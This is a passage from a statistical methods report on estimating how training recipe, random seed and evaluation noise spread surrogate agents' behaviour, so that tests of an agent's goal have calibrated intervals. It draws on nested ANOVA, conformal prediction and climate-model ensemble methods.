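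The goal average is the mean score over all the recipes a developer might have used. The recipe effect is the difference between one recipe's average and the goal average, and the seed effect is the difference between one agent's typical score and its recipe's average. Evaluation noise is the variation in an agent's score when it repeats the same test, for example because it chooses some actions at random. If the last three terms are independent, their variances sum to the total variance.

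Statisticians call this model nested because each seed belongs to only one recipe. Montana State University's *Nested Designs and Nested Factorial Designs* gives a factory example. An engineer measured the strain in glass parts from five machines, each with four heads, and took four measurements per head. She mistakenly analysed the data as if all the machines had the same four heads, when the factory had 20 different ones. Recipes correspond to the machines, seeds to the heads and repeated evaluations to the measurements. Seed 7 of a transformer and seed 7 of an LSTM are unrelated agents that share only a number.

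### Separating the variances

Suppose the tester trains n seeds of each recipe and evaluates every agent r times. The analysis starts from three mean squares:

| Mean square | How to calculate it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MS_noise | Variance among evaluations of one agent, averaged over agents | σ²_noise |
| MS_seed | r × variance among agents of one recipe, averaged over recipes | σ²_noise + r σ²_seed |
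| MS_recipe | n × r × variance among recipe averages | σ²_noise + r σ²_seed + n r σ²_recipe |

Each mean square includes the variation from the rows above it, so the tester subtracts:

σ²_seed = (MS_seed − MS_noise) / r

σ²_recipe = (MS_recipe − MS_seed) / (n r)

With only one evaluation per agent, the tester can't separate evaluation noise from seed variance, and the two count as one.

For example, suppose a tester trains surrogates on goal A with six recipes and five seeds of each, and evaluates each agent once. The score is again the share of levels on which the agent takes the left object:

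| Recipe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five seeds | 0.530 | 0.615 | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.875 |

The variance within recipes averages 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. The six recipe averages have a variance of 0.0149, and multiplying that by the five seeds per recipe gives a between-recipe mean square of 0.0745. The recipe variance is therefore (0.0745 − 0.0025) / 5 = 0.0144, a standard deviation of 0.12. In the example of one score with two verdicts, these variances reduced the odds from 55:1 to 1.8:1.

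The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between recipes:

ICC = σ²_recipe / (σ²_recipe + σ²_seed) = 0.0144 / 0.0169 = 0.85

It is also the correlation between the scores of two agents from the same recipe.

The subtraction matters because recipe averages differ by chance even when the recipe has no effect. With five seeds per recipe, the variance of those averages would be a fifth of the seed variance, and without the subtraction 17 per cent of the total variance would be attributed to recipes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns of this problem in its own comparison of four model variants with three seeds each, where noise alone would give the variants a share of the variance above zero.

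Comparing only the most extreme recipes exaggerates their effect further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, fine-tuned language models on pairs of mathematical skills and varied which skill came first. Among six pairs, the largest effect of order was 6.2 percentage points, but two repeats of that comparison gave +1.0 and −1.5 points. They also prove that the expected gap between the best and worst recipe grows with the number of recipes searched, even if all the recipes are equally good.

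Six recipes give only a rough estimate of recipe variance. In the example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ICC runs from 0.63 to 0.97, and the standard deviation between recipes could be from about 0.07 to 0.30. If the true recipe variance is small, the estimate can be negative. In the factory example, the estimated variance between machines is (11.27 − 18.86) / 16, or −0.47. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, but with so few groups, a zero estimate doesn't show that the groups are alike.

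### An interval for an agent from a new recipe

The tester wants to know which scores to expect from an agent with goal A and an unknown recipe. The best guess is the average of all the surrogates, 0.70. The uncertainty comes from the total variance of a new agent, 0.0169, and from the error in the average itself, 0.0745 / 30 = 0.0025. A 95 per cent prediction interval is

0.70 ± t × √(0.0169 + 0.0025)

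The multiplier t accounts for the error in the estimated variances. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information an estimate is based on. Six recipe averages give five degrees of freedom, so t = 2.57 and the interval is about ±0.36.

Five degrees of freedom is a conservative choice. Francq, Lin and Hoyer (2019), in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models*, recommend calculating the degrees of freedom from the total variance, part of which comes from the better-measured differences within groups. In the example, this gives 6.4 degrees of freedom and an interval of about ±0.34. In their simulations, intervals based on the degrees of freedom of the average were too wide, while those based on the total variance mostly contained close to the intended 95 per cent of new observations. These did worse when there were few groups and most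 of the variance lay between groups, but with one level of grouping and at least five groups, they contained more than 93 per cent.

A tester who trained 30 seeds of one recipe would instead get a standard deviation of 0.05 and an interval of about ±0.10. This interval would be correct for new seeds of that recipe, but on average it would contain only about 44 per cent of agents from other recipes.

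The interval of ±0.36 also assumes that the six recipes are a fair sample of what a developer might have used and that recipe effects follow a normal distribution, neither of which can be tested with six recipes. Researchers who combine medical studies also assume normality when they predict the effect in a new study, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. Their usual formula has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies, an adjustment that the paper describes as ad hoc. Using four degrees of freedom for the six recipes would widen the interval to ±0.39.

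The normal distribution is wrong at the top of the range, because it puts the upper end at 0.70 + 0.36 = 1.06, and no agent can take the left object on more than 100 per cent of levels. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) suggests transforming scores near 0 or 1 before calculating an interval. One option is to replace each score s with arcsin √s, calculate the interval on that scale and convert the ends back. For the six averages above, this gives an interval from about 0.31 to 0.97.

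### Dividing a budget between recipes and seeds

Lanyon and colleagues studied machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Researchers commonly train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. This has the same flaw as training many seeds of one recipe, because every run starts from the same model. Their formula for the variance of an average also applies to I recipes with J seeds each:

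variance of the average = (σ²_recipe + σ²_seed / J) / I

More seeds reduce only the second term. The mean of 30 seeds from one recipe has a variance of 0.0144 + 0.0025 / 30 = 0.0145, compared with 0.0169 for a single agent from a randomly chosen recipe. For estimating the average over recipes, the 30 seeds are therefore equivalent to about 0.0169 / 0.0145 = 1.2 independent agents. An unlimited number of seeds would still be equivalent to about 1.2, while six recipes with five seeds each are equivalent to about 6.8.

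If a new recipe cost no more than a new seed, the most precise average would come from giving every agent its own recipe. In practice, setting up a recipe has its own cost, c_recipe, on top of the cost of each training run, c_seed. The total budget is then

C = I × (c_recipe + J × c_seed)

Solving for I and substituting it into the variance formula gives

variance = (σ²_recipe + σ²_seed / J) × (c_recipe + J × c_seed) / C

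Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on J. One is J × σ²_recipe × c_seed, which grows with the number of seeds, and the other is σ²_seed × c_recipe / J, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of seeds per recipe is

J = √[(σ²_seed / σ²_recipe) × (c_recipe / c_seed)]

This rule doesn't depend on the budget C, so a tester with a larger budget should add recipes and keep the number of seeds per recipe the same.

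Suppose that setting up a recipe costs as much as ten training runs. With the variances from the example, J is √(0.174 × 10), or about 1.3. The table shows several ways to spend a budget equal to 120 training runs, assuming that the estimated variances come out at 0.0144 and 0.0025:

| Recipes | Seeds of each | Equivalent number of independent agents | 95% interval for an agent from a new recipe |
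|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10.8 | ±0.30 |
| 8 | 5 | 9.1 | ±0.31 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.9 | ±0.33 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.7 | ±0.40 |
| 1 | 110 | 1.2 | no estimate possible |

The interval narrows slowly because most of its width comes from real variation between agents. Even a tester who knew the average and the variances exactly would need an interval of ±0.25. The designs with two and five seeds are almost equally good, so the number of seeds matters little as long as there are many recipes.

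One seed per recipe is enough to estimate the total spread, but not how much of it comes from the recipe. Separating the effect of the recipe from that of the seed requires running some of the recipes with at least two seeds. A small pilot can estimate the variances used in the budget rule.

The right balance between training more models and repeating unlearning on each one depends on the measurement. For the unlearning method UNSIR, Lanyon and colleagues calculated that estimating accuracy on the data to be forgotten to within an interval 2 points wide would take, on average, 184 trained models with about three unlearning runs each.

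Training surrogates for every candidate goal with the same set of recipes also helps. If a recipe makes agents go left more often whatever their goal, its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one goal's average from the other's, so the tester can estimate the gap more precisely. The spread around each average stays as wide, because the agent under test still has its own recipe effect.

### Evaluation noise in a maze

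Reveron-Fonseca (*Memory or a Clock?*, 2026) separated evaluation noise from real differences between agents. He trained 30 seeds each of an LSTM and a simpler network without memory to pick up a red ball in small mazes. He tested every agent on the same 64 maps, then repeated the test three times with new random choices of action.

For the network without memory, the variances were:

| Source | Variance in a single game | Contribution to differences between agents' scores over 64 maps |
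|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | none, because all agents play the same maps |
| Seed and map combined | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |

The third row reflects maps that suit some seeds better than others. Noise dominates in a single game, but averaging over 64 maps reduces it to 37 per cent of the variance between scores, and to 16 per cent for the LSTM.

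Yes-or-no verdicts are much noisier. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having learned the task if its success rate was at least 75 per cent in two consecutive checks during training. Noise made up 76 per cent of the variance in this verdict, and replaying the 30 saved LSTM agents changed it for 8 of them. Detecting a 10-point difference between the architectures would take 11 seeds for the final success rate and 93 for the verdict. Testing each agent three times would lower these numbers to 9 and 46. Repeating a test usually takes much less computation than training an agent, so testers who rely on yes-or-no verdicts should routinely repeat their tests.

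The two architectures also differed far more than their seeds did. The LSTM succeeded in 84.0 per cent of games and the simpler network in 58.9 per cent, while the standard deviation between seeds was 8 to 9 points for both. A second experiment suggests that memory was not the main reason for the gap. Games ended after 32 steps and earlier success earned more reward, so it was useful to know the current step number. When Reveron-Fonseca added this number to the inputs of a memory-free network as large as the LSTM, the network's success rate on new maps rose from 65.1 to 91.7 per cent, close to the LSTM's 95.0. A tester who varied the architecture but not this input could therefore get the recipe variance badly wrong.

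### Training in stages

Many systems are trained in several stages, each with its own seed. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the seed at two stages of training a speech model. An encoder first learns to turn audio into a sequence of discrete units, and a language model then learns to predict the next unit. The researchers trained eight encoders with different seeds, then trained a language model on the output of each, using the same seed for all eight language models. They also trained eight language models with different seeds on the output of one encoder.

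The table shows the standard deviation in accuracy from each stage, in percentage points:

| Test | Encoder seed | Language-model seed | Encoder's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling real words from invented ones | 0.99 | 0.16 | 98% |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 0.97 | 0.38 | 87% |
| Choosing a story's ending over a random one | 1.05 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Choosing a story's ending over a plausible wrong one | 0.88 | 0.62 | 67% |

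Retraining only the language model would miss most of the spread. In the first row, the estimated standard deviation would be 0.16 instead of 1.00. This agrees with the MultiBERTs result, in which pretraining accounted for most of the variance. All the encoders came from one recipe, so the shares divide seed variance between two stages and don't estimate recipe variance. The calculation also assumes that the effects of the two stages add.

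Higuchi and colleagues then repeated the encoder measurement for five recipes, moving in steps from an older encoder to their new one. On the word test, the standard deviation between encoder seeds was 2.50 points for the oldest recipe; 1.69, 2.53 and 1.49 for the intermediate ones; and 0.99 for the newest. The newest recipe's seed variance was therefore about a sixth of the oldest's.

The nested model assumes the same seed variance for every recipe. If the variances differ, the mean square within recipes is only their average, and an agent from an unusually variable recipe could fall further from its recipe's average than the model predicts. A tester should compare the seed variances before pooling them, although with five seeds per recipe, only large differences will be visible.

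### The recipe's share depends on the behaviour

The recipe can account for most of the variance in one behaviour and very little in another, even among the same models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained speech models with every combination of three seeds and three compression settings, and measured how unequally they performed for different groups of speakers. For ethnicity, the seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variance and compression for 8.3 per cent. For gender and age, compression accounted for 87.5 and 90.8 per cent. These shares are imprecise because they come from only three seeds and three settings, but the difference between ethnicity and the other two is large.

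Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between ability and style. They randomly split a set of training examples in half and wrote the answers in each half using a different correct convention. They then compared training on one half after the other with training on a mixture. The arrangement had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it changed the share of answers that followed one convention by 27 percentage points on one set of examples and 44 on another. When both halves used the same convention, the change was only half a point. Accuracy can therefore vary little across recipes even when the choice between two equally rewarded behaviours varies a lot, and goal tests often measure such a choice.

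Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the data recipe explained much of the variation in how often models refused requests, but little of the variation in which requests they refused.

A tester should estimate the variances separately for each test, because an ICC from one set of levels may not apply to another.

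### Behaviour with two peaks

Averages and variances are misleading when agents fall into two groups. Suppose half of the surrogates with goal A take the left object on about 90 per cent of levels and the other half on about 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each group. The overall average is 50 per cent and the overall standard deviation is about 40 percentage points. A normal distribution with that average and standard deviation would make 50 per cent the most typical score for goal A, although almost no agent would score near it.

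The tester should instead model the probability that an agent belongs to each group. If p is the probability of the first group, and f₁ and f₂ are the distributions of scores within the groups, then

P(score | A) = p × f₁(score) + (1 − p) × f₂(score)

A beta-binomial model lets p differ between recipes. It draws each recipe's p from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For each recipe, the number of seeds in the first group then follows a binomial distribution with that recipe's p. The average of p over recipes is α / (α + β), and the ICC is 1 / (α + β + 1).

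Such a model can be fitted to real data from Chou and Hoang's transformers, which cover six recipes (two model sizes and three datasets) with 30 seeds each. The true rule was learned by 0, 0, 2, 10, 13 and 23 seeds in the six recipes, or 48 of 180 runs (27 per cent) overall. Matching the model's average and ICC to these counts gives an ICC of 0.42, with α of about 0.37 and β of about 1.01. Under this model, about a third of recipes would produce the true rule in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, and just over a fifth would produce it in more than half.

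Suppose a goal test checks whether an agent has learned this rule, with the 180 runs as surrogates for goal A, and suppose every agent with goal B learns it. If the agent under test has learned the rule, the odds on B rise by a factor of 1 / 0.27, or about 3.8. A tester who had trained only the recipe with 23 successes would have used a factor of 1.3, and one who had trained only a recipe with no successes would have used at least 10, even after allowing for a success rate low enough for 30 runs to miss.

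For a single agent and a single yes-or-no behaviour, this calculation uses only the average probability. The differences between recipes determine how precisely the tester knows that average. With an ICC of 0.42, the 180 runs give about as much information as 14 independent agents, so the standard error of the 27 per cent estimate is about 12 points, compared with about 3 if the runs were independent.

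Differences between recipes also matter when a tester has two agents from the same developer. If the agents were independent draws, the probability that both show the behaviour under goal A would be 0.27 × 0.27, or 7 per cent. But a recipe that produced the behaviour once is likely to produce it again, and the beta-binomial model gives 15 per cent. Seeing the behaviour in both agents therefore raises the odds on goal B by a factor of about 6.5 instead of 14.

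## Fitting and checking the spread for an agent of unknown training

Estimates of seed variance and recipe variance describe the recipes the tester sampled. They apply to the agent under test only if its recipe could just as well have been in that sample.

### When surrogates can stand for the agent

Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Quantities are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Suppose the agent under test pursues goal A, and someone mixes it with the goal-A surrogates and removes the labels. The set is exchangeable if nothing the tester knows before seeing the scores would help to pick out the agent.

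Weather forecasting has a simple example of a set that is not exchangeable. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) describes a Canadian forecast ensemble whose odd-numbered and even-numbered members come from two different weather models, so a member's number gives information about its forecast. The remedy is to split the ensemble by model into two exchangeable groups.

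Surrogates from several recipes with several seeds each have the same problem, because two agents from one recipe resemble each other more than two agents from different recipes. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, define a weaker condition for such data, hierarchical exchangeability. In their example, a study samples classrooms and then children within each classroom, and the condition requires the classrooms to be exchangeable with each other and the children to be exchangeable within each classroom. For surrogates, recipes correspond to classrooms and agents to children, so the agent under test is like a child from an unsampled classroom.

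A seed ensemble samples only the spread within one choice of architecture, hyperparameters and curriculum. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) describes retraining an AI weather model to get 34 versions and finds that the spread of their forecasts stopped growing at about 29. It concludes only that 29 versions adequately sample all possible versions with the chosen hyperparameters.

*Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) measures how far models depart from exchangeability by dividing the standard deviation between models by the standard deviation within them. It treats a ratio below 1 as a sign that the models are exchangeable. That threshold is too lenient for goal tests, because at a ratio of 1 differences between models still account for half the variance. In the example with six recipes and five seeds each, the ratio of recipe to seed standard deviation is 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4.

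Selection can also break exchangeability. If a developer trained ten seeds and released the best one, a randomly chosen surrogate is not comparable to it. The tester can fix this by selecting surrogates the same way.

### A prior over recipes

The tester can rarely sample at random from the recipes developers use, so they have to judge how plausible each recipe is. This prior over recipes should use whatever the tester knows about the agent. The model family narrows down the architecture. The approximate size matters because Pythia models of different sizes differed more than models with different seeds. The training period suggests which algorithms and default settings were in common use.

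One practical method is to collect the published settings of comparable agents from the same period and draw complete configurations from that collection. Developers tune settings together, so drawing each setting separately would produce combinations that no developer would have kept.

Suppose recipes 1 to 3 in the six-recipe example are recurrent networks and recipes 4 to 6 are transformers. The average score under goal A is 0.605 for the recurrent networks and 0.795 for the transformers. A tester who knows nothing about the agent's architecture weights both groups equally and gets an average of 0.70. If the tester is 80 per cent sure that the agent is a transformer, the average becomes 0.8 × 0.795 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.757. An agent that scores 0.55 then looks less like an agent with goal A.

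### Weights from tests that do not bear on the goal

The tester can also use the agent's own behaviour to see which recipes it resembles. This requires a neutral test, in which every candidate goal predicts the same behaviour but different recipes lead to different behaviour. For example, agents might have to walk around an obstacle with equally long routes on both sides. The tester should confirm that surrogates with different goals behave alike on this test, because otherwise the weights would favour one goal before the goal test begins.

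If the prior weight of recipe i is p_i, its new weight is proportional to

p_i × P(neutral behaviour | recipe i)

Suppose the agent under test passes 40 per cent of obstacles on the left, and seeds of one recipe vary on this test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With equal prior weights and a normal distribution, the six recipes get these weights:

| Recipe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
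|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles passed on the left | 30% | 50% | 35% | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| Average score on the goal test, under goal A | 0.530 | 0.615 | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| New weight | 24% | 24% | 34% | 5% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average under goal A is 0.64 instead of 0.70. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, from six recipes to about four.

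Climate scientists have argued for years about whether to weight their models by how well they reproduce the past climate. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, cite a 2010 result by Andreas Weigel and colleagues that weighting can make projections less reliable than treating models equally if the weights do not reflect the models' real skill. Sansom and colleagues instead use a regression across climate models to relate an Arctic region's simulated past temperature to its projected warming, then estimate the warming from the observed past temperature. This reduced the uncertainty by up to 30 per cent where the relationship was strong.

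A regression through the six recipes predicts a goal-test score of 0.63 for an agent that passes 40 per cent of obstacles on the left. The recipes' averages scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.12 without the regression. The two scores have a correlation of 0.87, but with only six recipes, one unrelated test in 20 would reach 0.81 by chance. A tester should therefore choose the neutral test in advance, for a good reason, rather than search many tests for the one that correlates best. Sansom and colleagues likewise reserve the term "emergent constraint" for relationships with a physical explanation.

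Using the goal test itself to set the weights would be circular. Suppose the agent scores 0.55 on it, and the tester gives more weight to the goal-A recipes whose surrogates scored close to 0.55. With a seed standard deviation of 0.05, the average under goal A moves from 0.70 to 0.56, and the score no longer counts against goal A at all. The same procedure would pull goal B's average towards 0.55 as well. The goal test should enter the calculation only once, in

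P(score | A) = Σ w_i P(score | A, recipe i)

where the tester has fixed the weights w_i beforehand.

### Discarding incompetent surrogates

Some surrogates never learn their task. Suppose competent surrogates with goal A collect the coin on 95 per cent of test levels, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a fifth of all surrogates are incompetent and collect it on 40 per cent of levels, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the overall standard deviation rises to 23 points. Most of that spread comes from including agents that a developer would have thrown away. When the agent under test is clearly competent, keeping the incompetent surrogates makes goal A compatible with almost any score.

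A surrogate with small training errors may still be incompetent. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) trained 50 networks that differed only in their random numbers. Some had small errors on the six-hour forecasts they trained on but made very poor longer-range forecasts. The study kept the 20 networks with the most skill at 60 hours.

Keeping only the best 40 per cent is reasonable for forecasting, but a tester who did this could lose real variation. If skill and goal-test score follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, keeping the top 40 per cent by skill reduces the variance of the goal-test score by 44 per cent and shifts its average by 0.77 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 17 per cent and the average shifts by almost half a standard deviation.

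The tester can filter whole surrogates, as well as checkpoints, by keeping those that are about as competent as the agent under test on levels where all candidate goals call for the same behaviour. This removes surrogates that are much better than the agent as well as those that are much worse. The tester should set the limits before looking at any goal-test scores and apply them to individual surrogates, not whole recipes, since a recipe that fails with half its seeds may still have produced the agent. A study like the Yokai one, which discarded 11 of 22 implementations for low scores, could report the spread with and without the discarded agents, so that readers can see how much the filter changes it.

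### Leaving out a whole recipe

The tester can check the fitted spread on agents whose goal and recipe are known:

1. Set aside every surrogate from one recipe.
2. Estimate the average and the variances from the other recipes, using the same weights and filters as in the real analysis.
3. Calculate an interval for an agent from a new recipe.
4. Count how many of the surrogates set aside fall inside it.
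5. Repeat this for every recipe and compare the overall share with the share that the intervals promise.

Setting aside single agents would not test how well the spread predicts an agent of unknown training, because other agents from the same recipe would remain in the sample and make the prediction too easy.

In the six-recipe example, 80 per cent intervals contain the averages of recipes 2 to 5 but miss those of recipes 1 and 6. Recipe 1's average is 0.53, below its interval of 0.55 to 0.92, and recipe 6's is 0.875, above its interval of 0.49 to 0.84. Seed ensembles do much worse. Of the 15 pairs of recipes, only 5 have averages close enough for the seed-only interval of about ±0.10 around one to contain the other.

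Four successes out of six are consistent with 80 per cent coverage, but they are weak evidence for it. If the six trials were independent, intervals with only 50 per cent coverage would still succeed four or more times 34 per cent of the time. The check can reveal a badly wrong spread, but confirming that a spread is right takes dozens of recipes.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, turn this check into a method for making intervals without assuming a normal distribution. They leave out each group in turn, predict it from the others, and record the size of the errors. The interval runs from the lowest of these predictions to the highest, widened on both sides by a margin based on the errors. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains at least a share 1 − α of the observations in a new group.

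The number of recipes and seeds limits this guarantee. With six recipes, δ can be no smaller than 1/7, and with five seeds per recipe, α can be no smaller than 1/6. The tester can therefore say, with 86 per cent confidence, that the interval contains at least 83 per cent of the agents from a new recipe. For typical seeds, the interval in the example would run from about 0.40 to 1.00. Duchi and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals can be too wide, and shorten them using a little information from the new group.

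### Ranks and ranges

A rank histogram checks the shape of the spread. The tester sorts the scores of k surrogates, notes where a new agent's score would fall among them, and repeats this for many agents or tests. If the new agents are exchangeable with the surrogates, all k + 1 positions are equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the spread is too narrow, because new agents often score near or beyond the surrogates' extremes. A dome means the spread is too wide, and a slope means the surrogates score too high or too low.

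The new agents have to come from outside the sample. Ranking each of six recipes among the other five would produce a flat histogram whatever the scores were, because one of the six is always the lowest, one the second lowest, and so on. One option is to use agents that other people have trained and whose goals are known. Another is to rank the agent under test among the surrogates on many neutral tests. With the variances from the example, a new agent would fall outside the range of nine surrogates about two-thirds of the time if they were seeds of one recipe, and a fifth of the time if they came from nine different recipes.

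A flat histogram does not prove that the spread is good. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) notes that a histogram can be flat for an unreliable ensemble or uneven for a reliable one, and that correlations also distort the result. Forty neutral tests of one agent are much less informative than tests of forty agents, because the agent's habits carry over from one test to the next.

The same reasoning about ranks gives the simplest interval of all. Take one agent from each of k exchangeable recipes. A new agent is equally likely to fall in any of the k + 1 positions, and two of these lie outside the observed range. The probability that the range contains the new agent is therefore

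(k − 1) / (k + 1)

| Recipes | 3 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the range contains a new agent | 50% | 71% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, prove a general version of this result. To get an interval with coverage 1 − α from one observation per group, their method needs at least 2/α − 1 groups, which is 19 for 90 per cent coverage.

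Adding more seeds of the same recipes helps only a little. If the 30 surrogates from six recipes were exchangeable with the agent, their range would contain it with probability 29/31, or 94 per cent. With the variances from the example, the probability is roughly 84 per cent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that build intervals from ranks in this way. Lee, Barber and Willett adapted it to grouped data. For surrogates with goal A, their method works as follows:

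1. Use some of the recipes to predict the score of an agent with goal A.
2. For every surrogate in the K remaining recipes, calculate the distance between its score and the prediction.
3. Give each of these recipes a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its seeds. The last 1/(K + 1) represents the unknown recipe, and the method treats its distance as infinite.
4. Find the smallest distance T for which the surrogates within T of the prediction have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The interval is the prediction plus or minus T.

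The interval contains the score of an agent from a new recipe with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of scores. A 90 per cent interval needs at least nine recipes in step 2, besides those used for the prediction. With exactly nine, T is the largest surrogate distance.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with three from Dunn and colleagues on simulated data, aiming for 80 per cent coverage. Half of the groups went into the prediction and half into the distances:

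| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| The same without the infinite distance | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| One random observation per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Separate safety margins within and between groups | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

With few groups, the guarantee makes the intervals wider than necessary. The method in the third row has the right coverage on average, but its intervals vary more from sample to sample because it ignores most of the data.

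A tester may also have a few earlier agents from the same developer whose goal is known. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. It uses half of the observations from the new group, here the earlier agents, to adjust the prediction and the other half to help set the width. The guarantee still holds if the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. A tester who ran extra seeds of the recipes that looked odd would violate this condition.

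Conformal coverage guarantees hold on average over many draws of recipes, so coverage may not be 90 per cent for the particular recipe behind the agent under test. An interval also does not provide the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. Conformal intervals are most useful for checking the normal distribution or mixture that the tester uses to calculate the odds.

### Climate models as a precedent

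Climate scientists have spent decades on a similar problem. They want to predict one system, the Earth, from a collection of models that resemble it to an unknown degree. Their ensembles correspond roughly to those a tester could train:

| Climate ensemble | What varies | Counterpart among surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | The starting state of one model | Seeds |
| Perturbed-parameter | Uncertain constants in one model | Hyperparameters |
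| Multi-model | Models from different research centres | Architectures |

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the uncertainty about future temperatures by source, using 15 models and three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. Internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations, accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the uncertainty about the next decade in most regions. For the fourth decade ahead, differences between models dominate almost everywhere and exceed 70 per cent at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, the choice of emissions scenario matters most over much of the globe. An initial-condition ensemble would therefore capture about half of the uncertainty for the near future but little of it later. A seed ensemble may likewise do better on levels that resemble training than on the unfamiliar ones that goal tests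 use.

Researchers have also disagreed about what a multi-model ensemble represents. Some treat each model as the truth plus an independent error, so the truth should lie close to the models' average. Others treat the Earth as exchangeable with the models. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued for the second view in 2010, and Annan explains the difference in a blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010). For climate sensitivity, the warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, the first view gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 3.4 °C and the second 2.1 to 4.4 °C. The first view also implies that adding enough models would make the prediction perfect. A tester would make the same mistake by using the standard error of the surrogates' average as the spread.

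Annan and Hargreaves then ranked observations of temperature, rainfall and air pressure among the models. The histograms were nearly flat and slightly domed, so the spread was, if anything, too wide. This gives some support to the idea that independently made choices can produce a spread of about the right size. But the test covers only the present climate, which modellers could compare with their results as they worked, and Annan notes that it doesn't show that predictions of the future are good.

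Climate models from different centres are also less independent than they look. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found strong similarities between models from the same institution and between models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component. A perturbed-parameter ensemble clustered separately from the structurally different models, so varying the constants of one model didn't reproduce the differences between models.

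Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced this ancestry through shared computer code. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (PCIC, 2024), they sorted 167 models from 38 centres into 14 families. The three largest families make up about 70 per cent of the latest international ensemble, up from 52 per cent of the previous one. Weighting the models by family lowered the estimate of climate sensitivity.

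Sansom and colleagues dealt with ancestry by keeping only 13 of more than 40 models, chosen to share as few components as possible, with no more than one from any centre. They kept all the available runs of those 13 to separate internal variability from differences between models. A tester can do much the same with surrogates. If four of six recipes are variants of one public codebase, the tester should either give the four together the weight of a single family, or keep one of them and use the saved computing for a less closely related recipe.

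### Error that all surrogates share

All the surrogates may differ from the agent under test in the same way. For example, the tester had to scatter the coins to make two candidate goals differ, but the agent may have trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Every surrogate might also have trained for less time than the agent. Neither the variance between recipes nor a leave-one-recipe-out check can reveal a shared difference, because every recipe in the sample has it.

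*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) introduced a way to allow for this when predicting a physical system from a simulation. The method represents reality as the simulation's output at its best settings plus a discrepancy term, as the textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* explains. For surrogates, this means adding a discrepancy term to the nested model's recipe and seed effects.

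The discrepancy has its own variance, which cannot be reduced by adding surrogates or estimated from their data. Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013) developed a related framework for climate models in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*. Sansom and colleagues adopt their suggestion of multiplying the standard deviation between models by a factor κ, where κ = 1 treats the Earth as one more model. Rougier and colleagues suggested 1.2 for surface temperature, and a process that models simulate less well might need a larger value.

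With κ = 1.2, the recipe standard deviation in the example of one score with two verdicts rises from 0.12 to 0.144, and the odds on goal B fall from 1.8:1 to about 1.5:1. The correct κ for surrogates is unknown. The best evidence would come from agents with known goals that other developers trained in their own way. If their scores fall further from the surrogates' average than the fitted spread predicts, κ should be larger. One such agent is not enough, since its distance from the average could come from its own recipe or seed.

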